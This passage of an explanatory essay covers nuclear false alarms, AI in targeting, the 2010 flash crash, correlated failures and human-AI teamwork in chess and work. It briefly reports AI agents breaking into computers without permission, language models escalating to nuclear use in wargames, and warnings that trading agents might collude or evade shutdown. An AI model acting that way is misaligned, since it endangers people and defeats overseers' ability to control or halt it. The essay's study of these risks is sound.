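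Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false warning reappeared. SAC again sent crews to start their engines. Podvig finds this hard to excuse, because everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. NORAD formally ruled out an attack within about four minutes, but SAC kept its crews on alert for another 13.

Official inquiries disagreed about how serious the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war, and considered the engine starts prudent, since bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. They also accepted the explanation that the duty officer had called the threat assessment to make sure everyone knew the alarm was over. Podvig thinks this was far too generous, because the officers could have ended the incident much earlier. GAO wrote in 1981 that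 the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified four years later that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators and GAO may both be right, because the senators were judging whether anyone had nearly launched a weapon, while GAO was judging whether the forces had started to react to a false warning.

The most alarming story from these years is hard to date. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979. Podvig connects them to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the numbers better. Gates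 heard the story from Brzezinski, so his account is second-hand.

A false alarm on one side could also cause the other side to raise an alarm. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off and raise their own alert. An unnamed official answered, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that received the warnings. The alarm came at a tense time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes how the United States was about to put new missiles in Europe, where NATO was planning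 an exercise on the use of nuclear weapons.

The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could only tell his superiors whether he believed it. After about five minutes he reported it as false, because five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike and he had doubts about the new satellites. Physics Today notes that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing, but they would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. Petrov therefore had less evidence than the Americans had in 1979 and 1980, and he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he told the broadcaster RFE/RL. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds as missile launches, and a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

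There is a good case that Petrov did not prevent a nuclear war, although he is often credited with doing so. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm before the political leaders did. Soviet forces also planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so on a warning alone the General Staff would probably have done no more than prepare the forces for a possible launch. They would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. This argument relies on what Soviet commanders planned to do, and nobody knows how frightened leaders would have behaved if Petrov had confirmed the attack. His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over his paperwork.

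### Why the alarms went no further

In all three years, people could compare the warning with something else. Suppose that on any given night a satellite system has a one in a thousand chance of showing a false attack, and a radar system has the same chance. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both do so on the same night is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If both sets of data pass through one computer that has a one in a thousand chance of falsely reporting an attack, the chance that both displays are wrong goes back up to about one in a thousand. In 1979 and 1980, the false attack data entered the system at NORAD, downstream of the sensors. Officers elsewhere could detect the errors because they received some sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

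Separate sensors do not help if they happen to fail at the same time, or if one gives a false alarm while another detects something real. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test would have been much more dangerous. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet navy fired four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one of them seemed at first to be heading for the United States. It is hard to judge how often such coincidences have nearly led to war, partly because we could only be counting them if we had survived them.

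People also need time to check whether a warning is real. Since the late 1970s, American war plans have included the option of launching missiles before the attacking ones land. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought that this weakened the older practice of confirming an attack first. Defenders of the option argue that without it, a surprise attack could destroy the land-based missiles in their silos. Wright replied in 2015 that even if the United States lost all 450 of them, its submarines would still carry hundreds of warheads and could retaliate later. If he is correct, a president can wait, and the pressure to decide within minutes comes from a policy that the government could reverse.

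The third condition is that somebody is free to disbelieve the machine, as Petrov was. The SAC duty officer in June 1980 had much less freedom, because his instructions were to alert the bombers on *any* indication of an attack. After the alarms, his superiors told him that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. NORAD also changed the format of its test messages and installed a display so that its own staff could see what it was sending to the other posts, which they had been unable to do before. Podvig suggests that the officers' checklists needed an option for when they did not trust the system and had no idea why it was behaving as it was.

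The early steps in the American procedure, such as starting bomber engines, were reversible, so officers could undo a mistake. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and a mistaken launch could have killed hundreds of millions of people, whether or not a nuclear war could cause human extinction.

### AI and the decision to launch

Governments have mostly promised that people will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision. Such promises are harder to turn into rules. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia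 voted against it.

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 arose from errors in the information that people used. No computer could launch a missile in any of them, so a ban on AI launching weapons would not have addressed those errors. Military officials want to use AI to help provide such information. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of some odd numbers. The officers at SAC could telephone NORAD and ask whether its sensors had detected anything. If NORAD did not know how the AI had reached its conclusion, the call might not settle much.

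An AI system that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data could be more accurate than the old programs, and might have recognised sunlight on clouds. But every reading would pass through one more component, and its errors would be harder to spot. The chip produced obvious nonsense, such as missiles that had already landed, whereas a language model can write a coherent explanation of a false attack. Officers would keep their independent check only if they could still see the raw sensor data and had the time and training to read it.

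Experiments with language models in simulated crises give some idea of the advice that leaders might receive from them. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on hundreds of expert-written scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others, and the models tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. A government that chose a model for its cost or its skill at programming could therefore get more aggressive advice without noticing.

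In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in about 95 per cent of the games, but rarely launched full-scale nuclear attacks. No model chose to give way, although the rules allowed it. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This is worrying because anyone responding to a missile warning always faces a deadline.

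These results do not show that a model would start a war if connected to real weapons. The models were playing a game in which nuclear strikes were among the allowed moves and nobody died. Newer models may also behave differently. The games tested whether a model would choose to escalate, rather than whether it would believe an alarm, which is what Petrov had to decide. A closer test would give a model the false data from 1979, along with satellite and radar readings that showed no missiles, and see whether it reported an attack.

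### The strike on the school in Minab

AI already helps choose targets in conventional war, where a mistake can kill many people but each strike is far smaller than a nuclear one. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

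AI's role in the strike is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir denies its software was responsible and says there is no evidence that it was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

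If Amodei is right about the final decision, a person approved the strike, so the human control that governments promise for nuclear weapons was formally in place. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, since many people work on targets at once and may have prepared the list weeks earlier. If the officials' account is correct, though, the same protections that stopped the nuclear alarms were lost. Old intelligence cannot independently check a target list built from it, and a warning is useless if the people approving strikes have no time to read it or no reason to doubt the system.

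A better program might also have prevented the strike, for instance by flagging that the information about the building was outdated. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so it is still unclear whether anyone looked at a recent picture of the school before approving the attack.

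## The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent in under five minutes, without any news to explain it, and most recovered within half an hour. Nobody intended the fall. The crash was at its worst for about fifteen seconds, and a safeguard in an exchange's computers halted trading before anyone could have made a telephone call. The officers who checked the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, had a few minutes to confer by telephone.

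### Futures, market makers and fast traders

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The contract at the centre of the crash was the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large American companies. The two sides settle the difference in cash instead of delivering shares. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, one E-mini is worth $50 times the index. With the index at 1,100, a contract is worth $55,000, so a 5 per cent fall costs the buyer $2,750 and earns the seller the same amount. A fund that owns many shares can therefore sell E-minis as insurance against a fall.

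Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference and try not to hold much, because the price may move against them. High-frequency traders often do a similar job with programs that can trade many times a second. In the E-mini market, none of them had a duty to keep trading when prices fell.

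Kirilenko and colleagues found that these two groups' combined net position never exceeded about 6,000 contracts in the four days up to and including the crash. The order on 6 May was for 75,000 contracts.

### From 2:32 to 2:45

The fullest account is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote together. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were already becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed, an old and rather conventional firm in Kansas. It used a program that followed one rule:

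contracts to sell = 9 per cent × contracts traded in the previous minute.

The rule ignored price and time. It works well enough if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program's sales target for the next minute is 1,800. But if other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000 in a minute, the target rises to 9,000, although nobody new wants to buy. The company had sold as many contracts in a day once in the previous twelve months. That sale, made partly by hand and taking account of price, took more than five hours, while this one took about twenty minutes.

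At first, high-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the sales, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought cheap E-minis in Chicago and sold the matching shares, or a fund called SPY that follows the same index. This spread the fall in prices to the stock market.

By 2:41 the high-frequency trading firms had bought more contracts than they wanted to keep, and their programs began to sell, often to one another. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 the programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, and finished with only about 200 more than they had started with. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato. The E-mini lost another 1.7 per cent in about fifteen seconds. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start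 of the day.

### The five-second pause

At that moment the computers of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The safeguard paused trading if a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction.

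When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept running and sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts during the recovery.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, were less certain that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of SPY trades reached the market later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started right afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the prices they saw made no sense, and returned when the labels showed that the reports were delayed. The researchers called this idea preliminary and acknowledged that the pause may have been necessary for the labels to appear. Since the E-mini stopped falling almost as soon as it reopened, the pause was probably at least partly responsible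 for the recovery.

Individual shares had no such pause, and their most extreme prices came later. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped together, their offers to buy disappeared. Stop orders from ordinary investors kept arriving and were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted only to satisfy a rule that they must always quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. Somebody paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal.

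After the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last earlier price, as the SEC later told Congress. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. The cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, since an investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back but would not have if the price had been $17. In June the exchanges proposed clearer rules, which the SEC (2010) published for comment.

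### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff blamed a very large order, sold clumsily in a market that was already short of buyers. The exchange, CME Group (2010), disagreed, replying that the fund company accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. CME was defending a customer and its own market, but the figure is a reasonable challenge to the staff's account. It doesn't rule out their explanation, though, because the program had by then been selling for about ten minutes and had used up much of the demand.

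In an early version of their study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders, the obvious suspects, did not start the crash but made it worse. In the published version, they claim only that the relation between these traders' trading and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before. If so, nothing had malfunctioned. Behaviour that had been harmless on Wednesday did harm on Thursday because there was a huge seller and hardly anyone else to sell to.

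*Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, in INSEAD Knowledge, describes research by Bart Yueshen and Albert Menkveld that puts more weight on the links between markets. Prices for the same securities drifted apart on different exchanges before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to collapse. At one point, sellers were offering E-minis at more than 1 per cent below what buyers would pay for SPY. The fund company was selling the cheaper E-minis, which cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by their estimate. Yueshen still thinks that nobody understands the true cause of the crash.

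Five years after the crash, the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, and British police arrested him. Sarao traded E-minis on his own account from Hounslow in west London. His program placed very large sell orders a few steps above the current price and moved them away whenever the price came close. To other traders, this looked like a crowd of sellers. The practice is called spoofing and is illegal. On 6 May his orders came to as much as $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book, the exchange's list of waiting orders, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

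Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He had faced charges carrying up to 380 years in prison combined. He had already spent four months in jail, and the judge gave him a year of home detention because he had helped the government catch other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

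Sarao's guilt doesn't show that he caused the crash. The court order found only that he had contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders. His program's orders were gone by 2:40, just before the steepest fall. The Justice Department's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records that he admitted manipulating the market from 2009 to 2014, yet no other day in those years had a crash like the one on 6 May. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders as far from the current price as his affect later prices, and found almost no effect. They could not rule out that some trading programs withdrew in response to his orders. In their simulation, a large sale in a market with few long-term investors was enough to produce a crash without Sarao, which supports the account given by the regulators' staff. The day after the staff's report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in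 *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

### Why people could undo most of the damage

Almost all trading in S&P futures went through one exchange, CME. Eric Noll, a Nasdaq executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that CME's pause was therefore in effect a market-wide halt. Shares traded on about a dozen exchanges with no common pause, and the disorder there lasted longer. Regulators soon introduced a common pause for shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* describes five-minute halts in any covered security whose price moves 10 per cent within five minutes.

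Relying on one exchange carries its own risk. In November 2025 the cooling system failed at the data centre that CME uses, and trading stopped for hours while engineers restarted chillers and brought in temporary equipment (Fortune, 2025).

The pause also worked without anyone knowing what was wrong, because the computers only had to detect that the price was about to leave a set range. People still disagree about the cause. Owners could also switch off their own programs, although in the stock market this removed buyers when sellers most needed them. Officials had the legal power to cancel trades before they became final. In 2010 shares and money changed hands three days after a trade, so on the evening of the crash the exchanges could still cancel a sale of Accenture shares at one cent each.

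### Failures with a common cause

Failures are correlated if they tend to happen together. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing on any day. If they fail for unrelated reasons, about ten fail each day, and a small repair team can cope. If a single shared fault causes every failure, all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average is still ten a day, but a small team cannot repair 1,000 computers at once.

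On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to a program that watches Windows computers for attacks. The update made the program look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that couldn't start were unable to download a correction. Staff had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file, often after typing in a long recovery key. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. About 97 per cent of the affected systems were back within a week.

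The trading programs of 2010 had different owners and code, but they reacted to the same falling prices. CrowdStrike's customers failed together because they all had the same faulty file. AI trading agents could fail together in both ways if many firms built them on the same few models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that such agents could make price swings worse by reacting in unison. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that her colleague Jonathan Hall added that they might collude. Both officials were warning about what could happen, not describing a crash that AI agents had caused.

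The Bank of England is considering "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A switch that stopped every AI agent at once would also remove their offers to buy, so the exchanges would probably have to pause trading at the same time.

### If nobody could switch the systems off

CME stopped the crash by pausing order matching for five seconds. It did not need anyone's cooperation, and it never switched off the fund company's program. An exchange could do the same to an AI system that nobody controlled, as long as the system could do harm only by trading there. An off switch would stop a system that was active in many places, even if those places had no shared way to pause activity.

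Neither protection would stop a system that acted across markets, hospitals and power grids and that no one could switch off. Each organisation would have to shut it out separately, after first realising that its own problem was part of a larger one. This would be harder still if the system could break into computers it had no permission to use, as some AI agents did in 2026. An automatic brake would also be difficult to design, because a hospital has no single number, like the price of an E-mini, that could be used to decide when to stop everything.

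People would also lack most of the power to undo the damage. Officials can cancel a share sale, but they can't undo a blackout or a death. People could still repair things by hand, as they did after the faulty CrowdStrike update, but those repairs took days even though the update had been withdrawn and the broken machines were doing no further damage.

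## Chess and paid work, where computers stopped needing human partners

After the faulty CrowdStrike update, technicians still had to repair many computers by hand. People are no longer needed in that way once a computer can replace them in their work instead of helping them do it. Chess players went through that change in about twenty-five years and kept a record of nearly every game. Such a change is harder to track in paid work, but most adults depend on paid work for their living.

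### Two amateurs and three computers

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before. He thought that a person and a program could play better together than either could alone, and in June 1998 he tried it in León, Spain, in a match against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which both men used computers. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov's explanation was that he was better at calculating and the computers cancelled that advantage, which is plausible, though six games are too few to prove much.

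Players called these partnerships centaurs. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament admitted any mixture of people and machines. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both versions of Hydra, a chess machine with up to 32 processors, failed to reach the last eight. Six of the eight teams that qualified were titled players with computers, and only one was a machine playing alone.

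The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. One of the grandmasters in the last four, Vladimir Kosyrev, had a rating of 2542. The standard formula for a player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. For Cramton against Kosyrev, d is 857, so without computers Cramton could expect less than one point from a hundred games. (American and international ratings differ slightly, but not by enough to matter here.) Kasparov, whom Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes, credited the pair's skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into a position. He concluded that weak players with a good method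 could beat strong players with a worse one.

This tournament had already made most of a grandmaster's knowledge worth much less, though many people remember it as proof that human judgement would stay valuable. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary, centaur and computer-only tournaments. Once computers joined in, skill at chess stopped predicting who would win. Skill at working with the computers mattered instead, and it was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. The program could replace the grandmasters' chess knowledge, but it made Cramton and Stephen's skill at working with computers more valuable.

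Even then, the centaurs' advantage over machines was not overwhelming. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later program to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers alone. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's choice of move, 85 were by freestyle teams. But the teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the machines'.

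### When the human partner stopped helping

In 2017 a program playing alone won a large freestyle tournament, and the best centaur, a human playing with a computer, finished third. Chess programs then began to use neural networks, which learn from millions of positions how to judge who is winning. Before that, programmers had mostly written the rules for judging positions themselves.

If people could still contribute anything to computer chess, it should show in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program they like. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship, used to beat opponents by finding ideas that their programs missed. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a move from 2017 that seemed at first to lose a piece. Programs that looked only a few moves ahead rejected it. Edwards looked further,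 checked the move with his computer, and won.

By the time he became champion, this had nearly stopped working. He won the title with two wins and fourteen draws. One of the opponents he beat had entered the wrong move by mistake, and the other seems to have abandoned nearly all his games. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), there was one ordinary win in the other 120 games of the final. There were no ordinary wins in the next final, which ended in August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, had died. The ten players whose games against him counted as wins shared the title.

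Edwards thinks that people may still be better at very long plans. In one game he spent 37 moves manoeuvring his opponent into advancing a pawn, which was further ahead than any program could calculate, but the game was still a draw. A contributor to *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that all these draws don't prove the human partner useless. If good play on both sides always leads to a draw, a person could improve the play without ever changing a result. He suggests testing Edwards and his computers against a novice running an ordinary program. Until someone does, it is fair to conclude that human partners no longer add enough to win games at the top level.

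Chess players still write the rules and can switch the programs off, so the programs gained no power over them when the partnership ended. Professional chess also survives, because spectators pay to watch people even though a phone can now beat any grandmaster. Some jobs may survive in the same way, because customers want a person to do them.

### Human-AI teams outside chess

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer's success there might not carry over to medicine or office work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected the experiments that could show whether it did. They searched 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. This gave 370 comparisons, which they put on a common scale:

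g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores.

A g of 0.5 means that the combination scored half a standard deviation higher, which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
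| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average an employer would have got better results from whichever of the two was better working alone. The gain in creative tasks came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The most important difference is between the last two rows. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together scored 90 per cent.

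Some arithmetic shows why a stronger AI can turn a useful partner into a harmful one. Suppose an AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases. A person checks its answers, corrects a fraction *c* of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overrules a fraction *s* of the right ones. Then

accuracy together = a − a × s + (1 − a) × c,

so the person helps only if a × s is smaller than (1 − a) × c. Say the person catches half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, the person can spoil up to 18 per cent of its correct answers and still be useful. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit is about one correct answer in 200. The person may be checking exactly as well as before, but there are far fewer mistakes left to catch and far more correct answers to spoil.

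*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial that fits this pattern, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped the doctors so little. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

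These experiments may understate how well people can work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people cannot learn when to trust the machine. When people received both feedback and an explanation of the AI's answer, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (g = 0.3). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). The first result rests on 24 comparisons, and its margin of error includes zero. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

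Newer experiments have mixed results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group as the 2024 study, finds almost the same pattern in a much larger collection: people with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). But *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with the model GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the arithmetic above is a reason to expect smaller gains with a better one.

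Combining separate judgements seems to work better than asking a person to supervise the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models did better than groups of only doctors or only models. Doctors and models made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. A radar is a good check on a satellite for the same reason. Doctors therefore keep a role in diagnosis for as long as the AI makes mistakes that they don't.

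### Tellers, operators and horses

An employer can keep people whose work a machine has partly taken over, and may even hire more of them. Whether that happens depends on two quantities:

jobs = amount of work customers buy × human labour needed for each unit.

Bank tellers are the standard example of jobs that survived automation. The economist James Bessen (2015) explains in *Toil and Technology* that cash machines reduced the number of tellers in an average American city branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Banks opened 43 per cent more city branches, partly because branches had become cheaper to run and partly because states and Congress were removing laws that restricted where banks could open them. Together, these figures imply that the total number of city tellers fell by only about 7 per cent. The tellers who remained spent more time selling loans and advising customers. Later,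 customers began to bank on their phones and stopped needing branches, and the number of tellers at American banks fell from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 by 2023.

Telephone operators lost their jobs much faster, because the machine did all the work. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American telephone network, which let callers dial a number without speaking to anyone. People made more and more calls, but growth in demand cannot save a job when each call needs no human labour. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched at different times. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were just as likely to find work, mostly in offices and restaurants. But ten years later, the existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working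 at all.

Working horses, unlike the young women, eventually had no other jobs to go to. During the nineteenth century railways increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations. The economic historian Gregory Clark (2007) notes in *A Farewell to Alms* that Britain had more than three million working horses in 1901, long after the steam engine arrived. Then lorries and tractors took over their work, and by 1924 fewer than two million were left. Clark observes that every one of those horses could have stayed employed at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

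Unlike horses, people can retrain, own machines, start businesses and vote for taxes, though they may lose political influence if no employer needs them. They also buy things, and sometimes prefer to buy them from one another. Retraining helps only while there is some job that machines do worse or at greater cost. The telephone operators' daughters had such jobs because a mechanical switch could only connect calls. Retraining would stop helping if an AI system could learn any new job as quickly as a person.

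### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

Economists often answer the horse analogy with the principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in a day a robot can write 100 letters or tend 10 gardens, while a person can write 10 letters or tend 10 gardens. The person is never better than the robot. But if the person moves from letters to gardens, a robot can move from gardens to letters. The same number of gardens are tended, and the economy has 90 more letters a day, because the robot writes 100 and the person wrote only 10. Some of that gain can go to the person as wages.

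This reasoning correctly shows that a person who can do something useful is worth hiring at *some* wage, but we need the price of a robot to work out how high that wage will be.

Suppose anyone can rent a robot for $20 a day, and manufacturers can build as many as people want at that price. Tending a garden by robot then costs $2. No employer who cares only about the garden will pay a person more than that, so a day's gardening earns at most $20. In general,

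highest wage per day = robot's cost per day × (person's daily output / robot's daily output).

The limit for letters is 20 × 10/100, or $2. The person chooses gardening, as comparative advantage predicts, and earns $20, ten times as much as a letter writer. If food and rent cost $30 a day, everyone in this economy can find work, but even gardening leaves them $10 short.

Scarcity is one of several things that could raise the limit or make it less important. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that computing power will always have some more valuable use than the work people do. If robots are so scarce that one earns $100 a day writing letters, renting one for the garden also costs $100 a day, and a gardener could earn up to that much. The rent can stay that high only while demand for robots grows faster than factories can build them.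 When manufacturers catch up, competition pushes the rent down towards the cost of making and running a robot.

Robots could also make life cheaper. If the cost of living fell from $30 to $15 a day, a $20 wage would be enough. Manufactured goods would probably become cheaper, but robots can't make more land, and their owners would compete with people for land and energy. Alternatively, $10 a day from shares or a government payment would close the gap between a $20 wage and a $30 cost of living. The limit also doesn't apply where the law requires a human or the customer insists on one, as chess spectators do.

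### Two models of an economy with AI that can do all work

Economists disagree about wages partly because they make different assumptions about what people can do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can.) Over time, machines take over increasingly complex tasks, which affects wages in two opposite ways. Workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers their pay. But businesses also accumulate more machines, and the scarce human labour those machines still need becomes more valuable.

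Wages can rise for ever if there is no limit to the complexity of what people can do and enough of the economy's work is very complex, because some work will always be left for people. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse to what a machine would cost. Wages can start falling earlier if automation moves faster than businesses can build machines. It is hard to believe that wages could keep rising in the very long run, because a human brain can perform only so much computation. They could still rise over the next few decades if the limit is far away.

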